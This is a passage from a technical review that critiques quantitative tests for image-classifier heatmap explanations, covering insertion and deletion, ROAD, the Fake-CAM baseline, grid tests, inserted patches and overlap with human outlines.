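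Agreement was better when the same score was computed with different fills. For the number of pixels restored on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.78 between a constant fill and blur, 0.70 between a constant fill and random values, and 0.60 between blur and random values. The correlations for the deletion curve were 0.87, 0.85 and 0.75 respectively, so region size was more sensitive to the fill.

Gevaert and colleagues also asked whether a score ranks the heatmap methods in the same order from one photograph to the next. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

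$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e} ,$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between rankings and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. Identical rankings give 1 and random ones give 0. Most scores had fairly low values, so the method with the best average may do worse than another on many individual photographs. Results also changed between collections. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, beat the cheaper DeepLIFT on 60 to 80 per cent of images by most scores. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it lost on most images.

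In a worked example on ImageNet, Grad-CAM beat DeepSHAP on most scores but did clearly worse on the number of pixels that must be masked to change the class. Grad-CAM's heatmaps are smooth and DeepSHAP's are fine-grained. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that such disagreements between scores may come from the difference between sufficiency and necessity.

#### A correlation that may come from confidence

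In *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Vandersmissen and Oramas (2024) compared eight heatmap methods on ImageNet photographs. For each method, they correlated its scores on different tests across photographs, reversing scales where necessary so that higher always meant better. On ResNet-50, the correlation between insertion and deletion was between −0.64 and −0.72 for every method. They concluded that the two tests rest on opposite notions of a good explanation.

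A simpler reason for much of this correlation is that the insertion and deletion areas both scale with the network's original confidence. Suppose the network has a confidence of 0.9 for one photograph and 0.3 for another, and the curves have the same shape, so that dividing by the original confidence gives areas of 0.7 for insertion and 0.2 for deletion in both cases. The raw areas are 0.63 and 0.18 for the first photograph, and 0.21 and 0.06 for the second. The first has a better insertion score and a worse deletion score, although the heatmaps are equally good. Such differences in confidence must have been common, because the study tracked the correct class even when the network predicted another, and about a quarter of ResNet-50's predictions were wrong.

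Ranking the eight methods by their average scores avoids this problem because they all explain the same photographs. The last column of the table gives the resulting correlations. ROAD is the deletion test that fills hidden pixels by interpolation.

| Tests | Across photographs, for one method | Across the averages of the eight methods |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion and deletion | −0.64 to −0.72 | −0.62 |
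| Insertion and ROAD | −0.67 to −0.90 | 0.90 |
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 | −0.33 |

Insertion and deletion still disagree, so that conclusion holds, but the other two relationships change sign. Vandersmissen and Oramas note that ROAD correlates strongly with simpler deletion tests, and they treat the choice between them as a trade-off between speed and theoretical soundness. But ROAD and deletion are not interchangeable for choosing a heatmap method. Integrated gradients ranks first on deletion and second to last on ROAD, which ranks the methods much as insertion does. Eight methods are too few for exact correlations, but a reversal this large shows that agreement across photographs is little evidence of agreement across methods.

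Vandersmissen and Oramas also applied a Gaussian blur to the heatmaps of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which are naturally sparse. SmoothGrad's insertion score rose from 0.387, the worst of any method, to 0.565, above plain occlusion. Integrated gradients' insertion score rose from 0.500 to 0.550, but its deletion score worsened from 0.059 to 0.134. Because blurring adds no information about the network, some of the large regions found for gradient methods may come from the speckled form of their heatmaps. Blurring the heatmaps before measuring region size would be an easy way to test this.

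The 2026 segmentation benchmark by Sakib and colleagues shows the same conflict. But in the 2026 breast-scan study by Poolpol and colleagues, making Grad-CAM class-agnostic worsened both scores. The two tests can evidently agree when a change damages the heatmap badly enough.

### A heatmap designed to be wrong

Another way to check a test is to give it an obviously useless heatmap. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) did this in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*. Their Fake-CAM doesn't use the classifier at all and gives every pixel a score of 1 except the top left one, which gets 0.

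Fake-CAM does extremely well on two common scores, average drop and increase in confidence. Both multiply the image $x$ by the heatmap $H$, scaled from 0 to 1, and run the classifier on the result. The drop for one image is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\; p(x) - p(H \odot x)\big)}{p(x)} ,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the class. With Fake-CAM, the product differs from a 224-by-224 photograph in one pixel out of 50,176, so the drop is almost zero. The other score is the share of images whose confidence rises. Changing one pixel should raise it slightly about half the time. In the study by Vandersmissen and Oramas, the best real method, RISE, had a drop of 14 per cent and raised the confidence in 44 per cent of images, so Fake-CAM would probably have beaten all eight methods on both scores. Sparse heatmaps have the opposite problem. Integrated gradients had a drop of 97 per cent, largely because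 multiplying by its heatmap leaves the image nearly black, and blurring the heatmap reduced this to 45 per cent.

This trick doesn't work well on region size because nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied. The restoring procedure has to choose their order without guidance from the heatmap, so the resulting region would usually be large. However, region size ignores the order of the pixels after the stopping point. Reversing that part of a ReX heatmap would leave its minimal-size score unchanged but would normally change its insertion and deletion scores.

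### Tests with a partly known answer

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) describes a test that places several photographs in a grid and connects the network so that the score for a class depends on only one of them. Any importance a heatmap gives to the other photographs is therefore wrong. The test needs no fill value or human judgement to show this.

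Plain gradients always pass, since the gradient is zero wherever a pixel has no influence. Grad-CAM can fail because it averages gradients over the whole layer. Suppose a channel has an activation of 3 in both halves of an image, but only the left half can affect the class score, with a gradient of 1. The average gradient is 1/2, so Grad-CAM gives both halves a heatmap value of 1.5. HiResCAM skips the averaging and gives the left half 3 and the right half 0. RISE can also give positive values to pixels with no influence, because it assigns them the overall average confidence.

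The answer is only partly known, because the test doesn't show which pixels matter inside the connected photograph. A heatmap that ranked those pixels at random would pass. The altered network is also not the one people want explained. Still, the test would combine well with region size, because every disconnected pixel that the procedure restores before stopping is certainly unnecessary. An experimenter could count those pixels to see how much of a large region is unneeded.

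#### Inserted patches

Chockler and colleagues use a weaker version of this idea with their "Photobombing" images. They insert patches that leave the classifier's prediction unchanged, then score each tool by the share of its region that lies outside the patch.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 0.974 | 0.955 | 0.975 |
| KernelShap | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.918 |
| LIME | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.895 |
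| Grad-CAM | 0.851 | 0.920 | 0.870 |

ReX does best on every network. KernelShap's figures again provide a rough estimate of chance. If the pixels it selects are nearly random, the patches cover about 8 per cent of the image. On that estimate, ReX selects patch pixels well below the chance rate, while Grad-CAM on ResNet50 selects them at nearly twice that rate. Some methods may select patch pixels more often because the patches have sharp edges or often lie close to the object.

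The correct answer is less certain here than in a disconnected network. A patch that leaves the top class unchanged may still affect the confidence, and a classifier could treat a dark rectangle as weak evidence for some classes. The patch's colour also matters, but the paper describes the patches as randomly coloured in one place and black in another. If the patch has the same colour as the fill, restoring its pixels changes nothing, so a method that works by masking is unlikely to select them except by accident.

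### Human outlines as a score

For VOC and ECSSD, the two collections with human-drawn object outlines, Chockler and colleagues also report how much of each region lies inside the outline. They say this measure corresponds most closely to what a person considers acceptable. That describes plausibility, and it conflicts with their own view that a good explanation may be unintuitive.

| Collection and network | ReX | Best other tool |
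|---|---|---|
| VOC, ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.32 (NoiseTunnel) |
| VOC, ViT | 0.55 | 0.26 (LIME) |
| VOC, ConvNeXt | 0.63 | 0.36 (NoiseTunnel) |
| ECSSD, ResNet50 | 0.62 | 0.67 (Grad-CAM) |
| ECSSD, ViT | 0.53 | 0.55 (LIME) |
| ECSSD, ConvNeXt | 0.57 | 0.68 (Grad-CAM) |

The results don't support the paper's claim that ReX is superior on all measures apart from deletion. ReX leads by a wide margin on VOC but never on ECSSD. (The discussion of ViT gives 0.73 and 0.72 as the ECSSD overlap for LIME and ReX, but these appear to be their insertion scores.) The difference between the collections is odd because it occurs with all three networks. VOC photographs often contain several labelled objects, so the choice of outline might matter, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

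The overlap may be worth reporting as a rough check for broken software. If an accurate classifier usually depends on the object, a tool whose regions nearly always lie elsewhere probably has a fault. But overlap can't establish that one working tool is more faithful than another. Vandersmissen and Oramas advise against such tests for the same reason. They found that the pointing game, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies inside a human-drawn box, correlated weakly with insertion and deletion.

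The overlap score can be too low for a region that is sufficient for the prediction. ResNet50 labels a piece of tennis shorts "tennis racket", but if the outline covers only the racket, that piece gets an overlap of zero.
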